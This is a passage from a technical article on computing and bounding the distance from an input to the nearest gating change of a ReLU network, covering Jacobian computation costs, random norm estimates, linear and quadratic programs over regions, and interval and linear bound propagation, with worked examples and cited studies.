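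| One backward pass per neuron | 444 million | All gates and one gradient |
| Batched reverse mode (jacrev) | 606 million | All gates and a block of gradients |

The recursion takes about half the computation of forward mode because it starts from J_1 = W_1, whereas forward mode recomputes the columns of W_1 by multiplying W_1 by every unit vector. Batched reverse mode takes more computation than separate backward passes because it sends every row through the whole network, even for first-layer neurons.

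For dense networks whose layers all have the same width, the recursion always needs the fewest multiplications. With M layers of n neurons, it takes (M − 1)n²d multiplications, while separate backward passes take Mn²d + M(M − 1)n³/2. The rule about outputs and inputs can therefore miss the best choice. For example, a network with 784 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons has more inputs than neurons, so the rule selects jacrev. But jacrev takes 43 million multiplications and jacfwd takes 85 million, while the recursion takes 24 million.

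A narrow early layer can make the recursion take more multiplications than separate backward passes. With a 10,000-dimensional input and layers of 10, 1,000 and 1,000 neurons, the recursion takes about 10 billion multiplications and separate backward passes take about 1.2 billion. The recursion carries a matrix with 10,000 columns through the wide layers, while each backward pass carries a single vector, which shrinks to 10 numbers before it reaches the input.

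Forward mode is usually better for convolutional networks, because it applies each convolution directly and these networks tend to have far more neurons than inputs.

### Memory, and a network with 270,000 inputs

A Jacobian with 3,072 neurons and 784 inputs has about 2.4 million entries and takes 9.6 megabytes in 32-bit floating point. The Jacobians of 64 images take 617 megabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary graphics card.

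Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, on colour images of 299 × 299 pixels. Each image has 268,203 input values, so the gradient of one neuron takes about 1.1 megabytes. The first convolution in the standard design has 64 filters and produces about 1.44 million neurons. Storing every entry of this layer's Jacobian alone would take 1.5 terabytes, although the filters contain only 9,408 weights. Lee and colleagues did not compute exact distances for this network and considered doing so impractical without a cluster of graphics processors.

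The program can avoid storing the Jacobian by computing a few columns at a time and updating each neuron's dual norm as it goes. This requires storing one number per neuron, or about 4 megabytes for a million neurons.

Time is still the main obstacle, because each image needs 268,203 forward-mode passes. At 2,000 passes per second, computing the distance for one image would take a little over two minutes, and all 3,840 test images would take about six days.

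That is slow, but the amount of computation Lee and colleagues used suggests that exact distances were feasible for at least a sample of the images. They measured how much the gradient could change within an l_∞ ball of radius 8/256, rather than the distance. Their search for the largest change used 4,800 candidates over 30 rounds, or up to 144,000 gradients per image. At JAX's estimate of three evaluations per gradient, this is more work than the exact distance would have taken, though the search has a different purpose, which is to compare gradients across many regions.

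### Sampling input axes

The training penalty uses only the average squared gradient norm over all neurons, which is much easier to estimate than each neuron's norm separately. Lee and colleagues pick k of the d input axes at random, compute those columns of the Jacobian, and multiply the sum of squares by d/k. This estimate is unbiased. With three of the 784 axes, a training step on MNIST took 0.00298 seconds, just over twice as long as an ordinary step. Accuracy and l_2 distances were comparable to those from the full calculation.

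The estimate for a single neuron can be useless. Neuron 5 in the example network has gradient (0, 0.2). If the program samples only the x1 axis, the estimated norm is zero, so the neuron appears unable to switch. If it samples only x2, the estimated squared norm is 0.08, twice the true value.

The problem is worse in convolutional networks, where a neuron near the input depends on only a small patch of the image. Lee and colleagues sampled 360 axes for the residual network. A neuron in the first convolution depends on 147 of the 268,203 inputs, so the sample misses all of them about 82% of the time. These errors matter less when averaged over more than a million neurons, but the boundary distance depends on the gradient norms of individual neurons.

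Without the factor d/k, the sum over the sampled axes is never larger than the true squared norm. Dividing |z_j| by the square root of this sum therefore gives an upper bound on neuron j's ratio. The smallest of these bounds is an upper bound on the boundary distance, and it falls towards the exact distance as the program adds axes.

### Estimating norms from random directions

Random directions work better than random axes because they mix all the inputs. Draw a vector v whose d entries are independent standard normal numbers. One forward-mode pass gives g_j·v for every neuron at once, and each of these numbers is normally distributed with mean zero and variance ‖g_j‖_2². After k independent directions, the mean of the squares,

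s_j = [(g_j·v_1)² + … + (g_j·v_k)²] / k,

is therefore an unbiased estimate of ‖g_j‖_2².

The relative standard error of s_j is √(2/k). If u is a standard normal variable, then u² has mean 1 and variance E[u⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2, so the average of k such squares has variance 2/k. Taking the square root roughly halves a small relative error, so the estimated norm has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2k).

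| Directions k | Error of the squared norm | Error of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 1% |

The error doesn't depend on the number of inputs or on how the gradient is spread across them. Using 200 directions saves about three quarters of the passes for 784 inputs and more than 99.9% for 268,203 inputs. An error of 1% requires 5,000 directions, so the exact calculation takes fewer passes for MNIST, which has 784 inputs.

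*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) explains that randomness helps when a program can only multiply a matrix by vectors, because any fixed set of test vectors fails on some matrix whose important directions barely overlap with them. *Make the Most of What You Have* (Epperly, 2025) studies how to estimate all row norms as a problem in its own right and develops estimators that make better use of the same number of matrix-vector products.

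Directions drawn from a normal distribution estimate only the l_2 norm of the gradient. For l_∞ distances, which require the l_1 norm, one can draw the entries of v from a standard Cauchy distribution instead. The median of |g_j·v| is then ‖g_j‖_1, so the sample median over many directions estimates it.

### Why the smallest estimated ratio is not a certificate

Dividing each |z_j| by its estimated norm and reporting the smallest result can greatly overestimate the distance. In the example network at (1, 0.5), suppose the program draws the single direction v = (0.2, −0.5). Neuron 4 has g·v = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so its estimated ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Neuron 5 gives the smallest estimate, 1, which is almost 16 times the true distance of 0.063.

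Using more directions shrinks the error, but the reported distance can still be larger than the true one. If one hyperplane is clearly the nearest, this happens whenever the estimate of its neuron's norm is too small, which is slightly more than half the time for any k because the distribution of s_j is skewed.

If many hyperplanes are almost equally near, the computed distance tends to be too small instead, because taking the minimum selects a neuron whose norm the program has overestimated. With 3,072 equally distant hyperplanes, independent errors and 50 directions, the result would typically be about a quarter too small. Whether the result is too large or too small therefore depends on how the hyperplanes are arranged, which the program can't determine without the exact norms.

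A safety factor gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Randomized residual-based error estimators for the Proper Generalized Decomposition approximation* (2019) gives sample sizes for this kind of estimate: 48 directions keep the error within a factor of 2 with probability above 0.9998, and 11 directions are enough for a factor of 4. The remaining failure probability of up to 0.0002 is for one vector. Summed over 3,072 neurons, it allows a probability of up to 0.61 that at least one estimate fails.

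Only underestimated norms can make the estimated distance too large, and a one-sided bound on that error is much tighter. The probability that an estimated norm is less than half the true one is at most (t·e^(1−t))^(k/2) with t = 1/4. For k = 48 this is about 2.3 × 10^−7, so the probability that it happens for any of 3,072 neurons is at most about 0.0007. Half of the smallest estimated ratio is therefore no larger than the true boundary distance with probability above 0.999.

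This takes 48 passes instead of 784, but it typically shrinks the radius by about half. The guarantee is also for one input, and across 10,000 test images the same bound allows an average of seven false radii. A backward pass for the apparently nearest neuron gives its exact ratio, which is an upper bound on the distance, but another neuron whose norm was underestimated may be nearer.

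## Linear and quadratic programs over the region

The boundary distance is the smallest of N ratios, so computing it doesn't require an optimisation solver. Fitting the largest ball into a region requires a linear program (minimising or maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints) only when the centre of the ball is free to move.

Four related questions do require optimisation. The table gives the size of each optimisation problem for Zhang and Wu's MNIST network, which has 784 inputs and 3,072 hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron contributes one inequality, and the lower and upper limits on each pixel add another 1,568, for a total of 4,640.

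| Question | Type of program | Variables | Constraints | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | none | – | – | 0 |
| Boundary distance within the pixel limits | one-variable search | 1 | – | usually a few |
| Which neurons form facets? | linear | 784 | 4,640 | 3,072 |
| Distance to one facet in l_2 | quadratic | 784 | 4,640 | 1 per facet |
| Distance to one facet in l_∞ | linear | 785 | 6,208 | 1 per facet |
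| Distance to one facet in l_1 | linear | 1,568 | 6,208 | 1 per facet |
| Largest ball anywhere in the region | linear | 785 | 4,640 | 1 |

A quadratic program has linear constraints and a quadratic objective. Solvers handle both types in polynomial time.

Let h_j(y) = z_j(x) + g_j·(y − x) be neuron j's affine form, and let s_j be 1 if the neuron is on at x and −1 if it is off. The region, including its boundary, is the set of points y with s_j h_j(y) ≥ 0 for every neuron j.

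### Keeping the ball within the allowed inputs

The exact formula measures distance through the whole input space. If pixel values must lie in [0, 1], the nearest point on a hyperplane may not be an image at all. Croce and colleagues therefore replace each neuron's ratio with the answer to a constrained problem:

minimise ‖y − x‖_p subject to h_j(y) = 0 and 0 ≤ y_i ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

The smallest constrained distance over all neurons is the distance within which every allowed input has the same gating pattern as x. The earlier proof still applies because the allowed inputs form a convex set, so the line segment from x to any allowed input stays in that set. If that input is closer to x than the smallest constrained distance, the segment meets no hyperplane.

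This problem has no closed formula, but its dual (an equivalent problem with one variable per constraint of a chosen kind) has a single variable, λ. In l_2, the best point for a given λ has coordinates y_i = x_i − λg_i, with any coordinate that would pass a limit set to that limit. As λ moves away from zero in the right direction, h_j(y) moves steadily towards zero, so bisection can find the correct λ.

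In the example network, suppose that x1 must be at least 0.95. Starting from (1, 0.5), the candidate points for neuron 4 are (max(1 − 3λ, 0.95), 0.5 − λ). The earlier contact point without this limit, (0.94, 0.48), corresponds to λ = 0.02. Now x1 stops at 0.95, so x2 has to decrease further to reach the boundary, which takes λ = 0.05. The contact point moves to (0.95, 0.45), and the distance rises from 0.0632 to 0.0707.

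Only the search changes for other norms. In l_1, a program moves the coordinate with the largest gradient entry until it reaches its limit, then the next largest, and so on. In l_∞, it moves all coordinates at the same rate and stops each one that reaches its limit. The contact point in the example is (0.95, 0.45) in all three norms. The limit raises the l_1 distance from 0.0667 to 0.1 but leaves the l_∞ distance at 0.05, because the l_∞ contact point already satisfied the limit.

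A program rarely has to solve this problem for every neuron. The unconstrained ratio is never larger than the constrained distance, which gives Croce and colleagues a stopping rule:

1. Compute all the ordinary ratios and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Solve the constrained problem for one neuron at a time in that order.
3. Stop when the smallest constrained distance so far is below the next ratio in the list.

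In the example, the first solve gives 0.0707 and the next ratio is 0.354, so the search ends after one neuron.

Including the limits raised Croce and colleagues' lower bounds on pointwise robustness by 20% on average. A gain of that size is plausible for images with a dark background, where many pixels are already at a limit and can change in only one direction. If the limits block movement toward a neuron's boundary in half of the coordinates, and the neuron's gradient entries all have the same magnitude, its l_2 distance grows by a factor of √2 and its l_∞ distance doubles. A distance computed without the limits is still a valid lower bound, because including them can never make the distance smaller.

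Some hyperplanes miss the allowed inputs. Jordan and colleagues give a test for this on any box, a set with a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate. On the box, h_j is smallest where each coordinate with a positive gradient entry is at its lower limit and each with a negative entry is at its upper limit. It is largest at the opposite corner. If zero is not between the smallest and largest values, the neuron cannot switch along that hyperplane within the box. The test takes one pass over the gradient.

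Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, screen hyperplanes for the same purpose using linear programs, which are unnecessary when the set is a box. For a box centred on the input, the test only compares the neuron's l_∞ ratio with the box's radius. For example, only the hyperplanes of neurons 1 and 4 pass through the box of radius 0.3 around (1, 0.5), because only those neurons have l_∞ ratios below 0.3.

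### Which neurons form facets

To test whether neuron k's inequality is redundant, one can drop it and see how low the neuron's affine form can go:

minimise s_k h_k(y) subject to s_j h_j(y) ≥ 0 for every other neuron j.

The inequality is redundant exactly when the minimum is zero or more. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (Liu, Cole and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to each neuron's inequality in turn, deleting each redundant one before testing the next. Deleting them immediately matters when two neurons define the same half-space. Each inequality then implies the other, so testing both against the full list would discard both and lose a facet.

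For neuron 1 in the example, the minimum of x1 + x2 − 1 under the other four inequalities is 0.1, at the corner (1.1, 0), so neuron 1 is redundant. For neuron 5, the program has no minimum, because without the inequality x2 > 0, x2 can decrease forever as x1 increases. Zhang and Wu avoid this by relaxing the tested inequality by 1 instead of deleting it. The minimum for neuron 5 is then −1, so neuron 5 forms a facet, and the minimum for neuron 1 is still 0.1. Gaines and Bi use the same relaxation and add that it reduces numerical errors.

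Xu and colleagues instead reverse the tested inequality and check whether any point satisfies the resulting list. If none does, the original inequality is redundant. This only requires a solver to find a feasible point, which is the first phase of solving a linear program. However, their test also counts a hyperplane that touches the region only at a corner as a boundary, even though it contains no facet, so an implementation should require the reversed inequality to hold by a small margin.

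These tests are needed because a neuron's ratio doesn't generally determine whether it forms a facet. Neuron 5 forms one with an l_2 ratio of 0.5, but neuron 1 doesn't, although its ratio is only 0.354. Only the nearest neuron's status follows directly from the ratios. If its ratio is strictly the smallest, it must form a facet, because all other affine forms are nonzero at its contact point, so a small patch of its hyperplane around that point lies on the region's boundary.

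Testing every neuron takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wu would have needed to solve 3,072 linear programs for each region, each with 784 variables, and they describe this computation as very heavy. To avoid it, they included all of a region's hyperplanes, even redundant ones, when they studied the angles between them. Removing redundant inequalities just to speed up one later program also makes no sense, since each removal requires solving a program of about the same size.

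The programs can be solved quickly when the input is small. Gaines and Bi solved programs with only 8 or 10 variables, using the commercial solver Gurobi on 32 processors. Their largest networks took up to twelve hours, in which they explored as many as 8 million regions of networks with 128 neurons. If they tested every neuron in every region, they ran about a billion tests, each taking roughly a millisecond of processor time.

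Random sampling finds many of the facets without any linear program. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hit-and-run method that starts at the input and follows random directions until they leave the region. Along a direction v, neuron j's affine form reaches zero after a distance of −z_j / (g_j·v), and the line first hits the neuron with the smallest positive value. Barring ties, every neuron hit this way has a facet.

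Sampling random directions can miss facets that are narrow as seen from the input. From (1, 0.5) in the example, neuron 4's facet covers 47% of all directions and neuron 2's only 6%. Ten random directions miss neuron 2's facet about half the time. A facet count from sampling is therefore a lower bound and tends to make regions look simpler than they are.

### How many facets a region has

Gaines and Bi prove that regions have at most 2d facets on average, where d is the number of inputs. They also prove that every region has at least d facets or as many facets as there are neurons in the first hidden layer, whichever is smaller. Zhang and Wu's network has 784 inputs and 1,024 neurons in its first layer, so for almost all weights, each of its regions has at least 784 facets. A redundancy test could therefore remove at most about three quarters of the 3,072 inequalities.

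Both results count facets anywhere in input space, and limits on pixel values can greatly reduce the number. The example region has four facets, but if both inputs must lie between 0 and 1, only neuron 4's facet remains, because the other three lie entirely outside that square.

Gaines and Bi trained small networks on synthetic clusters and counted the facets of every region to see how close the average number per region comes to 2d in practice.

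| Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Average facets | Limit (2d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 7.32 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 7.85 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 9.02 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 9.80 | 10 |

The last network has 64 neurons and about 5 million regions, and on average 85% of a region's inequalities are redundant. Adding neurons to the last layer always raises the average number of non-redundant inequalities per region, but that average can't exceed 2d. Extra neurons therefore create more regions without making the typical region much more complicated.

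The average is a poor estimate for the region around a data point. Gaines and Bi also examined networks trained on California house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and found that regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d facets in all three cases. These counts come from low-dimensional spaces. The house-price network has 8 inputs, and for the image networks they analysed only the last few layers, which take 5 and 10 inputs. It is still unclear how many facets surround a typical image in pixel space, and the only upper bound that holds for every region is the number of neurons.

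Fan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about averages, and found simple regions in both untrained and trained networks. They call a region simple if fewer than half of the neurons form facets. For Zhang and Wu's network that threshold is 1,536, so a "simple" region could still have 1,500 facets.

They also show how to build a network whose regions have many facets on average. The hyperplanes of all n first-layer neurons pass through one point, where they form a cone with n sides. The second-layer neurons slice only this cone. Each new slice has about n facets, so the average approaches n, which can be far above 2d. This doesn't contradict Gaines and Bi, whose theorem assumes that no more than d switching sets meet at a point. Weights that violate this assumption have probability zero under random initialisation, but someone can choose them on purpose.

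### The distance to a particular facet

The distance to any facet other than the nearest requires a program. Jordan and colleagues write it with a step v from the input. In l_2 it is a quadratic program:

minimise v_1² + … + v_d² subject to h_k(x + v) = 0 and s_j h_j(x + v) ≥ 0 for every other neuron j.

The other two common norms, l_∞ and l_1, give linear programs with the same region constraints. The l_∞ program adds a variable t, requires −t ≤ v_i ≤ t for every coordinate, and minimises t. The l_1 program adds a variable t_i for each coordinate, requires −t_i ≤ v_i ≤ t_i, and minimises the sum of the t_i.

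The next table gives the true facet distances from (1, 0.5), with the ratios in brackets.

| Neuron | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.0632 (0.0632) | 0.0667 (0.0667) |
| 5 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.510 (0.5) | 0.6 (0.5) |
| 2 | 0.7 (0.5) | 0.762 (0.707) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| 3 | 1.0 (0.667) | 1.0 (0.894) | 1.0 (1.0) |
| 1 | no facet (0.25) | no facet (0.354) | no facet (0.5) |

In l_2, the nearest points on the facets of neurons 5, 2 and 3 are the region's corners, (1.1, 0), (0.7, 1.2) and (1, 1.5). The ratio is exact for neuron 5 in l_∞ because every point from (0.5, 0) to (1.5, 0) is equally close to the input, and some of these points lie on the facet. It is not exact in l_2 because the single closest point, (1, 0), lies outside the region.

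The program for neuron 1 has no solution because no point on the neuron's hyperplane satisfies the other inequalities. A neuron whose program is infeasible is therefore redundant, so there is no need to run the redundancy test first.

These distances can be used to find the next neuron that could switch after the nearest one. Methods such as GeoCert solve these programs repeatedly as they extend the ball into neighbouring regions. Each ratio is a lower bound on the facet distance, so solving the programs in order of increasing ratio can also avoid some of them here. In the example, neuron 1 has the next smallest l_2 ratio after neuron 4, but its program is infeasible. Neuron 5 is next, with a facet distance of 0.510. The remaining ratios are at least 0.707, so neuron 5's facet is the second nearest, and neurons 2 and 3 need no program.

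Jordan and colleagues also skip neurons by considering only facets within an upper limit U on the distance. The one-pass test above can rule out every hyperplane that misses the box of radius U around the input. They report that solving a linear or quadratic program for every neuron is usually unnecessary.

### The largest ball anywhere in the region

When the centre c may move, both c and the radius r are unknown, and the task is to

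maximise r subject to s_j h_j(c) ≥ r‖g_j‖_q for every neuron j.

The gradient norms are constant within the region, so every constraint is linear in the ball's center c and radius r, and a single linear program finds the largest ball in any l_p norm. If the inputs are bounded, each c_i must also be at least r away from its lower and upper limits.

With x1 and x2 restricted to [0, 2], the optimum in the example is the ball from the first section, with centre (1.396, 1.023) and radius 0.604. It touches the hyperplanes of neurons 3 and 4 and the limit x1 = 2. Its radius is nearly ten times the boundary distance at (1, 0.5).

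If the program includes only the neurons' inequalities, the radius of the larger ball is an upper bound on the boundary distance of every input in the region, because the ball around each input is among the candidates. The bound can fail if the program also includes input limits, because the ordinary boundary distance ignores them. At (2, 1), on the edge of the allowed square, the nearest hyperplane is neuron 3's, at a distance of 0.894, which is larger than the ball's radius of 0.604.

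Zhang and Wu used the l_2 version of this program, with all 4,640 inequalities, to study how training methods affect the shape of regions. They compared ordinary training with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a standard mean and spread, and with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. All the MNIST networks had similar accuracies, between 97.5% and 98.3%, so accuracy alone can't explain the differences between their regions.

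They measured the radius for regions around test images and for regions on the decision boundary between a test image and the average image of another class. Batch normalisation gave the smallest radii. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions at the decision boundary. With or without dropout, regions at the decision boundary were usually narrower than those around test images, which fits the idea that the network needs more regions where its output has to bend. A larger learning rate made the radii vary more, but the effect was weaker with batch normalisation.

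They repeated the study with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which have 12,512 hidden neurons. Both techniques again narrowed the regions, and dropout's effect was again stronger at the decision boundary. The study shows that the training method can change the radius a lot, but it covers only a few small architectures, so batch normalisation may not shrink the radius in every network.

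A region with a small radius is narrow in at least one direction but may still be large. Gaines and Bi computed the radius and volume of the bounded regions in their MNIST network and found that the two were not closely correlated.

Zhang and Wu also gauged how far the regions can extend. For each test image and each of the ten digits, they searched the image's region for the point that the network most confidently assigns to that digit. Because the network's class scores are affine within the region, this problem is convex, though not linear. The distance from the image to the farthest of the ten points averaged 26.35 for one of the ordinarily trained networks and 7.61 for one with batch normalisation. For comparison, the cube of allowed images, with pixels between −1 and 1, has a diagonal of 56.

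Lee and colleagues found a median l_2 boundary distance of 0.0006 for their ordinary MNIST network. The networks and possibly the pixel scales differ, but the gap is so large that an image can probably lie extremely close to one side of its region while the region extends thousands of times farther in other directions.

The same search shows how many classes a region contains. In the ordinary network that Zhang and Wu trained with the larger learning rate, the region around a test image contained points from 1.1 classes on average. With a learning rate one tenth as large, it contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes, although the two networks had similar accuracies (97.8% and 98.0%). In the second network, having the same gating pattern as a test image is therefore very weak evidence that an input has the same class.

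## Bounds and estimates for networks too large for the exact formula

The exact formula needs the gradient of every neuron, which can take hundreds of thousands of passes for one large image. Methods that need less computation give bounds instead. Only a lower bound on the boundary distance certifies a ball on which the gradient stays constant, though an upper bound can show that a claimed radius is too large. The random estimates of gradient norms described earlier can be too high or too low.

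### Upper bounds from rays

As in the hit-and-run search for facets, move from x along a direction v, here with ‖v‖_p = 1. Neuron j's affine form reaches zero at

t_j = −z_j(x) / (g_j·v).

The smallest positive t_j is the exact distance to the first gating change along v, because the affine forms, even those of deep neurons, are valid up to that point. The ray leaves the region there, so this distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary.

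A forward pass gives every z_j, and one forward-mode pass gives every g_j·v, which covers both v and −v. Hinz and van de Geer (2021) use the same calculation in *Deep ReLU Programming* to choose step sizes when minimising a ReLU network, so that each step goes as far as the current affine formula holds.

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) repeat the step to find the regions along a line, even in 18-layer residual networks. They make every step at least 10^−6 long so that rounding can't leave the point stuck at the boundary it has just reached. About 2% of the regions they found were no longer than this along the line. A program that needs only the first boundary should drop the minimum step, which would overstate any distance below 10^−6. It should also rescale v to length 1, because the formula measures steps in multiples of v.

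The binary search that Lee and colleagues used for l_1 distances works along any ray and needs no derivatives. It doubles the step until the gating pattern differs from that of x, which gives a starting interval. Because the region is convex, if a point on the ray has the same pattern as x, so does every point between them, and the search can't miss the first boundary. Reducing a gap of 1 to below 10^−7 takes 24 halvings, each with a forward pass.

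Sometimes the distance along a ray is the quantity of interest. Lee and colleagues trained a recurrent network to identify speakers from sequences with 12 measurements per time step. For each single measurement, they computed how far it could rise or fall while the network's derivatives were guaranteed to stay constant. The smallest of these distances is the l_1 boundary distance. In an ordinarily trained network, the median of this distance over test sequences was 0.000177.

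In the example network, the rays from (1, 0.5) along −x1, −x2 and +x2 travel 0.0667, 0.2 and 1 before a neuron switches, and the ray along +x1 never leaves the region. The minimum, 0.0667, is the l_1 distance found earlier. With d inputs, computing all 2d axis rays takes d forward-mode passes. The same passes give the full gradient table, so axis rays save no computation when the goal is an exact distance.

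### Why random rays overestimate the l_2 distance

Let θ be the angle between a ray and the shortest path to neuron j's hyperplane. In l_2, the ray reaches the hyperplane after a distance of

(|z_j| / ‖g_j‖_2) / cos θ.

The squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each one averages 1/d for a random direction. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, or 1/28 with 784 inputs. About two thirds of random lines through x meet a given hyperplane at a point more than 28 times as far from x as the hyperplane's nearest point.

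Trying more rays improves the estimate only slowly. The best of 1,000 random lines, followed in both directions, still overestimates the distance to one hyperplane by a factor of about eight, although the exact calculation would take only 784 passes. Having many hyperplanes nearby helps about as much. If 3,072 hyperplanes were equally distant and randomly oriented, a single ray would typically travel about eight times that distance before meeting one.

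In a trained network on MNIST, Lee and colleagues measured a median l_1 distance nine times the median l_2 distance. This gap shows a similar effect, because each l_1 distance is the shortest distance to the boundary along any of 1,568 axis rays.

It is better to aim the rays:

1. Follow any ray and note which neuron switches first.
2. Compute that neuron's gradient with one backward pass.
3. Follow the shortest path to its hyperplane. If another neuron switches first, return to step 2 with that neuron.

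The bound falls with every new neuron, because the shortest path to a hyperplane is at most as long as the path along the ray that just hit it. A ray from (1, 0.5) in the direction (0.6, −0.8) first meets neuron 5's hyperplane, at a distance of 0.625. The shortest path to that hyperplane meets neuron 4's hyperplane at a distance of 0.2, and the shortest path to neuron 4's hyperplane gives a bound of 0.0632, which is the exact distance to the nearest boundary.

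The procedure can also stop before it finds the nearest boundary. From (1.35, 0.3), a ray aimed at neuron 4's hyperplane reaches it after a distance of 0.332 without crossing another hyperplane, although neuron 5's hyperplane is only 0.3 away. Starting from several random rays makes this less likely, but the result is still an upper bound on the distance.

### Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants and intervals

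A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If neuron j's pre-activation changes by at most L_j per unit of distance, the neuron can't switch within |z_j| / L_j of the input. The smallest of these distances over all neurons is a lower bound on the boundary distance.

The simplest Lipschitz constant is a product of layer norms. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. In the example network, the first layer's l_2 operator norm is √7 and neuron 4's weight vector (2, 1, −1) has length √6. Their product is √42 ≈ 6.48, so neuron 4 can't switch within a distance of 0.2/6.48 ≈ 0.031 from the input. The true distance is 0.0632.

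The bound is too small partly because it includes neuron 3, which is off and can't switch on within a distance of 0.894. Without neuron 3, the two norms are √2 and √5, and their product √10 gives the exact distance. This match is a coincidence, since the gradients of neurons 1 and 2 happen to be perpendicular and equally long. In general, the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most.

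The bound from the product of norms loosens quickly with depth. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares lower bounds on the l_∞ distance to a change of class on MNIST. For a two-layer network, the product of norms gave 0.00263 and the paper's Fast-Lin method gave 0.0308. For a three-layer network, they gave 0.00007 and 0.0222, so the ratio between them grew from about 12 to more than 300. These figures are for a change of class rather than a gating change, but the same products of norms enter both bounds.

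Interval arithmetic instead computes a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. In an l_∞ ball of radius ε around (1, 0.5), z1 lies in 0.5 ± 2ε and z2 in 1 ± 2ε, while neuron 3 stays off. Combining the worst cases gives

z4 ≥ 2(0.5 − 2ε) + (1 − 2ε) − 1.8 = 0.2 − 6ε,

which certifies a radius of 0.033. The true l_∞ distance is 0.05, because z4 can fall by only 4ε. The two worst cases can't happen together, since lowering x2 reduces z1 but raises z2.

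As long as no neuron switches, these ranges grow in proportion to ε, so a program can find the certified radius without trying different values. Let s_j be the growth rate of neuron j's range. In the first layer, s_j is the dual norm of the neuron's weights. In later layers,

s_j = sum of |w_jk| s_k over the neurons k of the previous layer that are on.

By the triangle inequality, s_j is never smaller than ‖g_j‖_q, so the smallest |z_j| / s_j is a lower bound on the boundary distance. The bound holds in any l_p norm and takes about as much computation as one more forward pass.

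First-layer neurons get their exact ratios. The table shows the bounds for the second layer.

| Neuron | Exact l_2 ratio | Product of norms, l_2 | Growth rates, l_2 | Exact l_∞ ratio | Growth rates, l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0632 | 0.0309 | 0.0471 | 0.05 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Growth rates also become loose with depth, because they ignore cancellation between positive and negative weights. With standard random initial weights and layers of n neurons, each layer after the first multiplies the l_∞ error by about 0.56√n. For 300 neurons, the error grows by a factor of about ten per layer, or nearly 1,000 by the fourth hidden layer.

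Even loose bounds can reduce the work of finding the exact distance. The stopping rule that Croce and colleagues use for pixel limits also applies here, with |z_j| / s_j as the lower bounds and one backward pass to compute each exact ratio. In the example, one backward pass, for neuron 4, is enough in both norms. In a deep network, the program may have to compute most of the deep neurons' gradients before it can stop.

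### When linear bound propagation is exact

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, which interval arithmetic discards. Fast-Lin and CROWN are two versions of it. For each neuron in turn, layer by layer, they do the following:

1. Use the ranges already computed to sort the earlier neurons into stable neurons, which provably keep their state on the whole ball, and unstable ones.
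2. Replace the ReLU of a stable neuron by the identity if it is on and by zero if it is off.
3. Enclose the ReLU of an unstable neuron between two lines. If its range is from l to u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, with slope u/(u − l) in Fast-Lin and any chosen slope from 0 to 1 in CROWN.
4. Substitute backwards to the input, which gives one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound on the pre-activation.
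5. Minimise the first and maximise the second over the ball, using the dual norm.

If all earlier neurons are stable, step 3 never applies. The substitution then multiplies the same weights and 0/1 gates as the gradient calculation, so both affine bounds equal the neuron's affine form. Step 5 gives the exact range,

z_j(x) − ε‖g_j‖_q to z_j(x) + ε‖g_j‖_q.

It follows that linear bound propagation certifies every neuron as stable exactly when ε is at most the boundary distance. (A range that only touches zero counts as stable here.)

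If ε is at most the boundary distance, then ε‖g_j‖_q ≤ |z_j(x)| for every neuron. The first-layer ranges are always exact, so by this inequality they don't cross zero, and the whole layer is certified stable. This makes the second-layer ranges exact, so that layer is certified too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer in turn.

If ε is larger, at least one neuron has ε‖g_j‖_q > |z_j(x)|. In the earliest layer with such a neuron, that neuron's range crosses zero, and the range is exact because all neurons in the preceding layers are certified stable.

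Bisecting on ε therefore converges to the boundary distance itself. For neuron 4 in l_∞, the range is 0.04 to 0.36 at ε = 0.04 and −0.04 to 0.44 at ε = 0.06, and it first includes zero at ε = 0.05.

If the program computes linear bounds for all neurons, one run at any radius ε where they are all stable gives every ratio in the exact formula, without bisection. At such a radius, half the width of a neuron's range divided by ε is the dual norm of its gradient. For example, at ε = 0.01, z4 ranges from 0.16 to 0.24, so the norm is 0.04/0.01 = 4 and the ratio is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

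Some programs skip neurons that a preliminary interval pass has shown to be stable. One is Luna, a C++ tool that LeCates and Wu (2026) present in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. They justify this by saying that the interval bounds of stable neurons are as tight as CROWN's, which is true in the first layer but not in general. At ε = 0.03, interval arithmetic gives z4 a range of 0.02 to 0.38, while the exact range is 0.08 to 0.32. Bisection still works because it uses only the signs of the bounds. Calculating ratios from the widths would give 0.033 for neuron 4, a valid lower bound but not the exact ratio.

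### Cost and current software

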